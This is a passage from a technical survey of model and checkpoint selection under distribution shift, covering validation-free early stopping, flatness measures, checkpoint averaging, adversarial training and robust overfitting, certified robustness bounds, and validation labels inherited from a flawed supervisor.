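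Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, turned this into a stopping rule. Suppose there are M training examples and D weights. Let g_k be the average slope for weight k, and s_k² the variance of that slope between examples. If the true gradient were zero, g_k would be roughly normal with mean zero and variance s_k²/M. The rule computes the log-probability of the observed gradient under this assumption and stops training when it is higher than its expected value, which happens when

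(1/D) Σ M g_k² / s_k² < 1.

Each term is a signal-to-noise ratio. With 10,000 examples and slopes with a standard deviation of 2 across examples, the noise in an average slope is about 0.02. If the average slopes are around 0.1, the ratio is 25 and training continues. Training stops once the average slopes fall below 0.02. When training uses small batches, the batch size replaces M.

The gradient rule was most useful when data were scarce. On a breast cancer dataset with 200 training examples, Mahsereci and colleagues set aside 60 for validation in one run, but the validation loss never rose, so it gave no stopping point. The gradient rule used all 200 examples and stopped at a lower test loss than the validation run ever reached. On handwritten digits with 10,000 validation images, the rule did as well as validation-based stopping or better in three runs with small batches. When each step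 used the whole training set, the rule stopped too early, with a test loss of 0.12 compared with 0.09 for validation-based stopping.

The rule assumes that training passes through a better model before reaching the lowest training loss. In a synthetic example, Mahsereci and colleagues started from weights for which this was false, and the rule stopped training too early. *GradES* (2025) applies gradient-based stopping to transformers to make training faster.

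None of this detects a shortcut. In the coloured digits, colour does predict the label in the source distribution, so the gradient towards using it is large compared with the noise, and the rule lets the network learn it. A source stopping rule, like source validation, can work on a shifted target only if the shift hurts performance by about the same amount at the best stopping point for the source and the best one for the target. This assumption is plausible for artificial fog, where checkpoints stayed close to one line, but it failed in Srinivasan's low-light experiment, where even a perfect source rule would have stopped too late.

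### Stopping when predictions become unstable

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2024) proposes a stopping rule for training sets with many wrong labels. A network usually learns from the correctly labelled examples first and fits the wrong labels later. The method, Label Wave, estimates when this transition happens by counting the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.

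In their experiments, this count first fell with the test error as the network learned the common patterns. When the network began to fit the wrong labels, its predictions on other examples also became unstable, and both the count and the test error rose. More than half of the correctly labelled examples no longer went eight epochs without a wrong prediction. Later, as the network memorised individual labels, the count fell again but the test error stayed high.

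Label Wave therefore stops at the first minimum. It smooths the count by averaging it over the last few epochs, then applies the usual patience rule to the average instead of a validation score.

The table shows test accuracy (%) for ordinary training with 40% of the training labels wrong. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | 5% held out for validation | 10% | 20% | 30% | Label Wave |
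|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 46.0 | 43.7 | 51.0 |

Label Wave also beat every validation split when used with six other training methods designed for noisy labels. Part of the advantage comes from training on all the data. If we extend the trend between 30% and 5% held out linearly to zero, the extra data account for a little under half of Label Wave's lead over the 5% split on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on CIFAR-100. But when Yuan and colleagues compared prediction changes with validation accuracy on sets of equal size, prediction changes ranked checkpoints more accurately.

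The chosen checkpoint's average accuracy was within one percentage point of the best in the run across noise rates from 10% to 80% and several architectures and datasets. These differences are not exact. In two settings, the chosen checkpoint's reported accuracy is higher than the reported maximum, which is impossible if both figures come from the same runs.

Yuan and colleagues say that Label Wave does not work with little or no label noise, because the count may never rise, but that early stopping may be unnecessary then. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 9% and 17% wrong labels and on ImageNet. Consistent with this limit, they found no real advantage over a validation set. With 17% wrong labels, Label Wave failed to detect overfitting and chose a checkpoint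 with 81.2% accuracy on one architecture, compared with 82.3% for a validation set of 10%.

Their own rule, gradient-weight alignment, computes the cosine similarity between the network's last-layer weights and the update that each training example alone would cause. The score is the mean cosine, reduced when a few examples have extreme values. The rule selects the checkpoint with the highest score after the first tenth of training. On CIFAR-10, the selected checkpoints were on average 0.4 points more accurate than those selected with a 10% validation set.

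Hölzl and colleagues also tested the chosen checkpoints on images with artificial blur, noise and weather effects. Checkpoints chosen by alignment scored about 0.55 points higher on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.67 points higher on corrupted ImageNet images than those chosen with a 10% validation set. Shrinking the validation set to 1% also gained about 0.5 points on ImageNet, so most of the improvement there probably comes from having more training data. The smaller set lost about 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, where the choice of checkpoint seems to matter more. Source accuracy usually ranks models well under this kind of shift, so the results don't show that alignment would avoid a shortcut.

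### Flatness and the generalisation gap

Researchers also use other training signals to compare finished models. The best known is flatness, which describes how slowly the loss rises when the weights move away from their final values. Near a minimum, changing one weight by a small amount δ raises the loss by about λδ²/2, where λ is the curvature. A change of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 if λ is 2, but by about 1 if λ is 200. For a whole network, researchers often use the curvature in the direction where it is greatest, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives).

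The argument for choosing flat models is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, and a model in a flat region gets only slightly worse. This requires the shift to act like a small displacement of the surface, but a reversed shortcut is a much larger change. Curvature also depends on how the weights represent a function. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes the curvature without changing any prediction.

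Even a good measure of generalisation can rank models wrongly. The generalisation gap under shift is the target loss minus the training loss, so

target loss = training loss + gap.

Suppose we knew both gaps exactly:

| | Training loss | Gap | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Selecting the model with the smaller gap gives model B, which is worse on the target. The signal is useful by itself only if the training losses are nearly equal or rank the models in the same order as the gaps. Adding the training loss to the signal would solve the problem only if the signal estimates the gap in the same units as the loss, which a measure that merely correlates with the gap does not do.

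In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) compared such signals on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They trained three kinds of convolutional network with many hyperparameter settings and used each signal to try to choose the run with the smallest gap in accuracy. A normalised regret of 0 in the table means the chosen run always had the smallest gap, and 1 means it always had the largest.

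| Selection rule | Normalised regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |
| Clean validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 |

Nakai and colleagues warn that the run with the smallest gap may not be the most accurate on the target. In this table the two should have similar target accuracy, because they kept only runs with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01. A misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so such a run misclassifies at most about 1.4% of its training examples. The flattest models may therefore be slightly better choices here than those with the highest validation accuracy, but the intervals overlap, and Nakai and colleagues did not fix the filter in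 advance. The signals were also less useful for some hyperparameters than for others. For one architecture, many signals did no better than chance at ranking two runs that differed only in learning rate.

### The biology study

Nagarsekar and colleagues tested whether geometry can replace validation when validation stops ranking models correctly. They expected it to help more as rank transfer got worse. In each replication, they trained 48 networks with different learning rates, weight decay, dropout, widths and depths for 100 epochs without early stopping, and every selection rule chose among those same 48 networks. They ran 20 or 30 replications per task, drawing new settings each time.

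The tasks covered two molecular properties, the activity of protein variants, and the response of cancer cells to drugs absent from training. Rank transfer was moderate to high on the molecular tasks, about zero on the protein tasks, and 0.19 on the unseen drugs.

They used the largest Hessian eigenvalue and a measure of their own that takes less compute, the average squared activation of the hidden units on training examples. With squared error, the activations of the last hidden layer determine the curvature with respect to the output weights, so large activations mean high curvature there. The full measure also averages over layers and adjusts for their width, steps that the mathematical bound does not cover. For both measures, the rule is to choose the network with the lowest value.

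The table gives the median squared error on the target, excluding networks in which more than half of the hidden units were inactive. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Rank transfer | Validation | Activation measure | Largest eigenvalue | Random | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat solubility of unfamiliar molecules | 0.72 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.535 | 0.477 |
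| Amylase, an enzyme | 0.01 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic core of proteins | −0.10 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 23.0 | 20.6 |
| Response to unseen drugs | 0.19 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Better candidates existed in every row, but neither measure found them reliably. On the molecular task, validation already worked well. On the hydrophobic core, the activation measure was about as good as validation, and the eigenvalue was worse than a random choice. Selecting by the sum of the validation and activation ranks improved results slightly on some tasks but raised the error on the hydrophobic core in 22 of 30 replications.

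The amylase result looked much better before the removal, when the activation measure beat validation in all 20 replications and lowered the median error from 2.54 to 1.15. But the networks it selected had collapsed. A median of 99.8% of their hidden units were inactive, and they predicted almost the same value for every protein, close to the average training label. Inactive units make both measures low, so rules that select for flatness can favour networks that have learned almost nothing.

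The lower error was real, because the active networks extrapolated so badly that predicting the average was nearly the best choice. But a biologist looking for the most active variants needs to rank them, and a constant prediction can't do that. With the collapsed networks removed, the advantage shrank to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.108 after correction for multiple tests). A median of only 11 of the 48 candidates remained, so this task provides little evidence about selection among working networks.

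The hydrophobic core is the clearest failure because collapse doesn't explain it. Every test variant was fitter than every training variant. The best candidates had about twice the learning rate and four times the width of the networks that validation chose. Validation on more of the less fit variants could not show that these settings would work better on the fitter ones. Curvature was misleading, because among networks of the same size, those with sharper minima had lower target error (rank correlation −0.76).

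After controlling for architecture and learning rate, the activation measure's correlation with the gap was 0.16 to 0.35 on the molecular tasks. On the hydrophobic core it was −0.30, so choosing the lowest value favoured networks with larger gaps. A developer would need labelled target data to detect this change of sign.

In a separate test, Nagarsekar and colleagues applied artificial shifts of increasing strength to the molecular data. Under the stronger shifts, the activation measure had a lower error than validation in five of six cases, a better result than on the protein tasks. However, they found no level of shift at which it reliably became the better of the two. All the networks were small and trained from scratch, so the results may not apply to large pretrained models.

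Another experiment shows why selection can still work on a harder target. Nagarsekar and colleagues moved the examples that all the networks found difficult from the validation set to the target. Rank transfer rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one replication and 0.71 in another, although they had expected validation to fail. All the networks lost accuracy on the same examples, so their order hardly changed. The researchers built this split from the networks' own errors, so it can't show how validation performs on a real shift.

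### Keeping the final checkpoint

Another possibility is not to choose at all and to keep the last checkpoint. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much validation data a selection rule needs to beat this default. They fine-tuned language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, saved 11 or 31 checkpoints per run, and tested three rules on the same validation examples:

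- generated accuracy, which chooses the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly;
- checkpoint agreement, which finds the most common answer among the checkpoints for each question and chooses the checkpoint that gives it most often, without using labels;
- validation loss, which chooses the checkpoint that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers.

The table shows the gain in test accuracy over the final checkpoint, in percentage points, averaged over 60 training runs.

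| Rule | 32 validation examples | About 310 examples | 95% interval with about 310 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | −0.31 | +0.01 | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Checkpoint agreement | −0.14 | +0.15 | −0.08 to +0.37 |
| Validation loss | −0.75 | −0.70 | −1.37 to −0.09 |

More validation data improved the first two rules, but neither clearly beat the final checkpoint. In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, with 1,024 validation examples, their gains were 0.09 and 0.12 points, again with intervals that included zero. On a larger set of mathematics questions, selection by generated accuracy with 1,024 examples gained 0.35 points, with an interval from −0.36 to +1.34. Chang and colleagues therefore found no validation set size at which selection clearly beat the final checkpoint, though their intervals do not rule out a small benefit.

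Choosing between checkpoints of similar accuracy may require many examples. Suppose two checkpoints are equally accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions. The standard error of their measured difference is then about √(0.1/n), which is 5.6 percentage points with 32 examples, 1.8 with 310 and 1.0 with 1,024. If one checkpoint were better by half a point, it would take about 16,000 examples for that difference to be twice the standard error. With fewer examples, the selected checkpoint may have scored higher only by chance.

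Chang and colleagues showed this luck by choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half of the test questions and scoring it on both halves. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used for selection but by only 0.05 on the other. The halves were random parts of the same test set, so the difference between these gains is due to sampling noise, not a distribution shift.

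Selecting a checkpoint by validation loss gave worse results than using the final checkpoint, and increasing the example budget almost tenfold changed the result by only 0.05 points. Validation loss measured the probability of the reference answers, while the test measured whether the generated answer was correct, and the two favoured different checkpoints. More examples improved the estimate of the loss but did not remove this mismatch.

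A shifted target causes the same kind of persistent error, because a larger validation set doesn't change how much performance each model loses under the shift. Developers can check for sampling noise by repeating the selection on several random parts of their validation set. If the selected checkpoint differs between parts, the choice is unreliable even for the source distribution. A checkpoint selected on every part may still be the wrong choice for the target.

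Keeping the final checkpoint avoids this noise, but someone still has to choose the training length, such as one epoch. Chang and colleagues trained for 249 to 756 steps on small datasets. The final checkpoint would be a poor default in Yuan and colleagues' experiments with many wrong labels, because test error rose once the network began to memorise those labels.

### Averaging instead of choosing

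A developer can also combine candidates. An ensemble runs several models on each input and averages their predictions. Suppose the correct value is 10 and three models predict 12, 9 and 15. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 25, with a mean of 10. The average prediction is 12, with a squared error of only 4. In general,

squared error of the average = mean squared error − variance of the predictions.

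The ensemble therefore does at least as well as a randomly chosen member would on average, and better whenever the members disagree. The best member may still beat it, as the second model does here. The same inequality holds for log loss when we average predicted probabilities. It holds on every input, so it needs no assumption about the target distribution. It also means that if an attacker changes the inputs, the worst loss they can cause the ensemble is at most the average of the worst losses they can cause each member. The error rate has no such guarantee, because an average can fall on the wrong side of the decision threshold even when most members are right.

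Weight averaging combines the models into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one member. Late in training, the weights often move around within a region of low loss, so the final checkpoint depends partly on where they are when training stops. If this movement adds 0.10 to the loss and the loss surface is roughly quadratic, averaging ten independent positions reduces the addition to 0.01. Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so the real benefit is smaller. The average also depends less on the exact stopping point. If it includes one checkpoint from each of the last 50 epochs, training for one more epoch replaces only one of them.

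Averaging weights has no general guarantee, unlike averaging predictions. Two networks trained from different random starting points may use their hidden units for different purposes, so the average of their weights may work badly. Weight averaging is safer for checkpoints from one run or for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

Older results support weight averaging in those cases. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues averaged weights along a training run and got flatter solutions with higher test accuracy than ordinary training. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the weights of models fine-tuned with different hyperparameters. The resulting model had higher mean accuracy across shifted versions of ImageNet than the single model chosen on source validation data.

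Neither kind of averaging removes an error that all the members share. If every checkpoint classifies the coloured digits by colour, so will their average. Averaging also protects only partly when the target loss changes steadily during training. If the loss rises linearly from 0.30 to 0.40 over the last 50 epochs, averaging the predictions of those checkpoints guarantees a loss of no more than about 0.35, compared with 0.40 for the final checkpoint. In Srinivasan's low-light runs, an average over the second half of training would have left out the checkpoint that scored best on the target, which came at 2,000 iterations.

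## Clean validation data and adversarial test inputs

Validation often fails because the developer has no data resembling the test distribution. Under adversarial attack, it can fail even when the developer knows the attack and trains the model to resist it, if they choose the final checkpoint using clean data.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the training inputs as they are. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss that any permitted change to each input could cause:

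min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the perturbation set, the set of permitted changes. For images, Δ usually contains every change that alters no pixel value by more than ε, which is called an ℓ∞ limit. A common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and white. A change this small is hard to see.

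Computing the inner maximum exactly at every training step is infeasible for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random change within the limit. Each step computes how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts any change that is too large back to the limit. With a limit of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a change of 7/255 might grow to 9/255 and then be cut back to 8/255. After about ten steps, the network trains on the altered images. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so a ten-step attack makes training take about eleven times as much computation.

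### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that training for too long does serious damage here. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error reached its minimum shortly after the first cut and then rose, while robust training error kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table compares the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error with the end of training, under ℓ∞ attacks:

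| Dataset | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean error was slightly lower at the end of training. A developer choosing between the two CIFAR-10 checkpoints by clean error would pick the later one, with a selection regret of 8.2 points of robust error. The attack adds 29.3 points to the earlier checkpoint's error and 38.0 to the later one's, but the developer cannot see this difference in clean data.

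Clean and robust error can change differently because clean error depends only on which side of the decision boundary an image lies, while robust error also depends on its distance from the boundary. Suppose a correctly classified test image must change by at least 10/255 to cross the boundary, and further training reduces that distance to 5/255. The network still classifies the clean image correctly, but an attack limited to 8/255 can now succeed.

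*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes rising clean accuracy as part of the usual pattern, and recent runs often show it too. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the clean accuracy of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a standard optimiser rose from 80.0% to 82.5% between its best and last checkpoints, while its robust accuracy fell from 44.1% to 37.2%.

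This pattern does not always hold. In the ImageNet run above, which continued training an already published model, clean error rose by 13.5 points. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) also reports a CIFAR-10 run in which clean accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.2% as robust accuracy fell from 54.6% to 44.9%. Clean validation would have favoured the earlier checkpoint in both cases, but a developer could not have known that this checkpoint was also the more robust one without measuring robustness.

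### Validating on attacked data

The obvious remedy is to attack the validation images as well. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured robust error on them during training, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error. On a smaller network than the one in the table, that checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint of the run.

Validating on attacked images requires no new labelled data, because the attack can be applied to clean images. If the target consists of source images under the same attack, this is ordinary source validation with a different loss, and Seldin's guarantee applies. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a robust error rate near 47% is about 1.6 points, small enough to detect an eight-point rise.

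Checkpoint choice changed comparisons between algorithms. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% with the plain method, using the same architecture and attack, by keeping an earlier checkpoint. They used the test set to choose that checkpoint, but the TRADES result also relied on an early checkpoint.

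Clean validation data can also lead to a poor choice of hyperparameters. In TRADES, the setting β controls how strongly training penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images. Wang and colleagues tried seven values of β and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. Clean accuracy was highest at β = 2 (92.5%), where robust accuracy was lowest (62.3%). Robust accuracy was highest at β = 5 (63.4%), where clean accuracy was 91.1%. Across the seven settings, the rank correlation between clean and robust accuracy was −0.68. Selecting by clean accuracy would therefore have chosen the least robust network, although the regret is only about one point.

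### What makes robust overfitting stronger or weaker

Training against a weak attack causes little or no robust overfitting. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained networks with ε from 0 to 10/255 and found robust overfitting only at the larger values.

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) attribute this to wrong labels. An attack can make an image of a cat somewhat ambiguous, but training still labels it "cat" with full certainty. If the right label for attacked images gave "cat" a probability of only 90%, keeping the old label would be equivalent to at least 10% label noise. A larger ε distorts the images more and so adds more label noise. As evidence, they attacked a set of training images once and then trained a network normally on the fixed result. The network overfitted, but it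 did not when they replaced the attack with random noise of up to 80/255.

Yu and colleagues instead trace robust overfitting to attacked images with a small loss. Removing these images from training stopped the overfitting, while removing those with a large loss did not. This result is still consistent with the label-noise explanation, even though a wrongly labelled image should have a large loss. Most of the effect came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped, and a network that was memorising wrong labels would also produce such images.

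More training data can remove the problem. Wang and colleagues took an existing image generator for CIFAR-10, trained without outside data, and mixed its output into adversarial training. The number of weight updates stayed the same however many images they generated. The table shows robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

| Generated images | Best epoch out of 400 | Highest robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
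|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.9% | 63.7% |
| 20 million | 399 | 65.2% | 65.1% |

With 20 million images, longer training raised final robust accuracy from 64.8% after 400 epochs to 68.4% after 2,400, and the best epoch in the longer run was 2,358. A developer with that much data can fix the training length in advance and keep the last checkpoint.

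Very long training may also reverse the effect. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, the robust test error of a large network began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In medium-sized networks the error rose and did not fall again, and in small ones it fell throughout. An early-stopping rule with an ordinary patience would stop training before the second fall, but Dong and colleagues do not propose training this long as a practical remedy.

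### Causes and remedies since 2025

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that robust overfitting occurs because the network comes to rely less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help the network rule out animals, but they also raise its score for "truck" when the image shows a car. Once the robust training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. In their CIFAR-10 run, the network's use of shared features rose until its most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108 of 200, and had dropped sharply by the end.

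This would explain why soft labels help. A soft label might give an image of a car a small probability of being a truck, so the network is penalized less for using wheels. When Wei and colleagues used soft labels from another trained network, the best and last checkpoints used shared features to a similar extent. Soft labels would also reduce the label noise that Dong and colleagues describe, so their success is consistent with both explanations.

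Some training methods reduce the need to choose a checkpoint. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one in which the attack and the training step optimise different objectives. Its last checkpoint was about as robust as its best. With early stopping, it performed about as well as older methods, so its advantage is that developers don't need adversarial validation data.

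Yan and colleagues found almost no difference in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints when they trained one CIFAR-10 network with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss. Robust accuracy was 46.1% at the best checkpoint and 46.2% at the last. With Muon, a recent optimiser popular for large models, robust accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.8%. They recommend early stopping on attacked validation data when training with Muon.

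### Sudden failure of single-step training

To save computation, developers often replace the multi-step attack with a single large step. This training can fail abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues distinguish it from robust overfitting because a stronger attack on the training images reveals it, while robust overfitting appears only on held-out images.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports a CIFAR-10 run in which robust accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch. Across checkpoints 100 batches apart, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while ten-step robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. Selecting on clean validation accuracy would therefore choose the network after the collapse.

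A weak attack on the validation data would be misleading in the same way. Pan found that robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse. The loss surface around each image had changed so that short attacks got stuck while longer ones still found errors, which is known as gradient masking. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which the network learns to recognise the limited range of single-step perturbations as if they were a backdoor trigger.

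Pan's remedy keeps a moving average of the weights and measures robust accuracy under a ten-step attack on validation images after each epoch. If this accuracy falls more than eight points below its previous best, the method resets the weights to the average. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, while every observed collapse began with a fall of at least 9.6. With the eight-point threshold, one run ended with a robust accuracy of 50.6%. Raising the threshold to ten points delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

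Two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs without the guard collapsed, while none of the four with it did. But Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The reset also failed for the simplest form of single-step training, because the average collapses too. In one run, robustness on test images disappeared while the score on attacked validation images stayed high, so even a ten-step validation attack can miss a failure.

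### Measured robust error is a lower bound

Let W(h) be the worst-case error of model h, the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change causes a wrong answer. An attack finds some of these changes and misses others. If A(h) is the error it finds and M(h) the error it misses, then

W(h) = A(h) + M(h),

so A(h) is a lower bound on W(h). The model with the lower A need not have the lower W:

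| | Error the attack finds | Error it misses | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 80% |

Validation with this attack selects model B, and the regret is 30 points. Here too, more validation images would not help, and more candidates may lead to a worse selection. In a long search, the model with the lowest measured error may be one that happens to block this particular attack, as Pan's collapsed networks blocked the three-step attack.

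Smaller reversals also occur among healthy networks. The next table compares four fast training methods on CIFAR-10. LIET and NuAT are earlier methods, and the ℓᵖ method comes from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which links catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated in a few pixels.

| Method | Robust accuracy, 50-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
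|---|---|---|
| ℓᵖ method | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| LIET | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| NuAT | 54.6% | 50.1% |
| Pan's method | 54.6% | 50.5% |

The method that did best against PGD did worst against AutoAttack. The AutoAttack results differ by less than a point, so choosing the wrong method would make little difference here. AutoAttack is also only a set of attacks, so its ranking of the methods may not be the true one.

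### Unforeseen attacks and attackers who adapt

The attacker may also make changes outside the set that the developer considered. An ℓ∞ limit allows small changes to every pixel. An ℓ₁ limit restricts the total change, so an attacker can spend it on large changes to a few pixels. Yan and colleagues trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks alone and then tested them against several types:

| Optimiser | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ attack | Robust accuracy, worst of three attack types |
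|---|---|---|
| Muon | 46.7% | 4.9% |
| Standard (SGD) | 44.1% | 8.0% |

Validating with the ℓ∞ attack favours the Muon network, but the other network is more robust when the attacker can choose between attack types. Even the more robust network is wrong on 92% of inputs in that case.

Validating on a single attack type is unsafe even when the network was trained against several. Yan and colleagues trained a larger network with Muon against both ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ attacks. Between the best and last checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 76.4% to 86.5% and ℓ∞ robust accuracy fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%, but ℓ₁ robust accuracy dropped from 47.7% to 11.1%. They therefore advise selecting checkpoints by accuracy on the union of the attacks, where an input counts as correct only if the network withstands all of them. This gives a tighter lower bound on worst-case error than any single attack does, but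 it cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Withholding a known attack type, as in the work on prompt detectors, at least tests how a candidate performs on an unfamiliar attack.

A fixed validation attack also cannot replace testing by an attacker who studies the finished model. The fixed attack exists before the model does, and the developer can keep changing the model until that attack fails. Rice and colleagues list several defences, including methods for detecting attacked inputs and methods that only made gradients harder to use, that looked successful until researchers designed stronger attacks.

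*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) proposes a defence for models that match images to text, and tests it with an attack tailored to the defence's components. For the classes used in training, average robust accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 27.5% under ordinary PGD to 23.6% under the tailored attack. If a rival defence had scored 25% under PGD and nobody had designed an attack for it, it would be unclear which defence was more robust. A fair choice between defences therefore requires a comparable effort to break each one, which takes a lot of work and depends on the skill of the people doing it.

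### Certified upper bounds

A certificate is a proof that no change in the perturbation set can alter the model's answer on a given input. If we count every input without a correct, certified answer as an error, we get a certified error C(h), and

A(h) ≤ W(h) ≤ C(h).

Suppose the certified errors of models A and B in the example above are 60% and 85%. Model A's worst-case error then lies between 45% and 60%, and model B's between 30% and 85%. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove which model is better. But choosing model A guarantees an error of at most 60% on the validation inputs under any attack within the perturbation set. If model B's measured error were above 60%, model A would certainly be better.

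Upper bounds can also rank models wrongly, and loose ones are of little use. One simple method multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change to its input. Yan and colleagues derive a version that certifies a prediction only if the correct class's score exceeds the next-highest score by more than √2 · ε · (product of the layer factors), where ε limits the Euclidean length of the change. They do not present this result as a tight certificate. With ε = 0.5 and 18 layers that each stretch by at most 1.5, the required margin is about 1,045, which a normal network would not approach. The network may still be robust on that input, but the bound cannot show it. If every layer's factor were 1, the required margin would be only 0.71.

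Tighter certificates generally require more computation. In their 2020 review of the field, Rice and colleagues describe exact methods that treat the network as a system of constraints and search it completely, and note that certification does not always scale to large convolutional networks. Looser methods need less computation, and developers can train a network to have tighter certificates, though this restricts what it can learn. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of each input and certifies the majority answer with high probability, so each certified prediction takes many runs of the network.

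A certificate lets a developer select a model without guessing the attacker's method. Certified error is a fixed property of the model and the clean input, so the developer can estimate it in the usual way on validation inputs from the source distribution. The developer still has to assume that the attacker starts from similar inputs and stays within the perturbation set. A certificate for pixel changes of up to 8/255 does not cover a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign. For a prompt detector, even defining the set is hard, because an attacker can rewrite a malicious request in any words that preserve its purpose.

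## Validation labels that contain the supervisor's errors

A validation set can mislead even when its inputs come from the target distribution, because its labels may be wrong. Suppose a developer uses an old detector to label a log of recent prompts, trains a new detector on some of them and validates it on the rest. The new detector gets the highest score by reproducing the old one's labels, including the wrong ones.

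Take 1,000 validation prompts, of which the old detector, here the supervisor, labels 200 wrongly:

| New detector | Right where the supervisor is right | Right where the supervisor is wrong | True accuracy | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the supervisor | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 80% | 100% |
| Copies a quarter of its errors | 770 of 800 | 150 of 200 | 92% | 82% |
| Perfect | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 100% | 80% |

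Validation ranks these detectors in exactly the wrong order. With two classes, let a be the supervisor's accuracy and s the share of its mistakes that the new model gets right. Then

true accuracy = validation score + (1 − a)(2s − 1).

The order is correct if every candidate has the same s, or if the supervisor's errors are random, because no model can predict random errors. If the supervisor flips a random 20% of labels, a model with 90% true accuracy scores 74% and a perfect one scores 80%. Label Wave, the stopping rule for noisy training labels, is meant for random errors. When the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, the labels amount to a concept shift.

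### Weak-to-strong generalization

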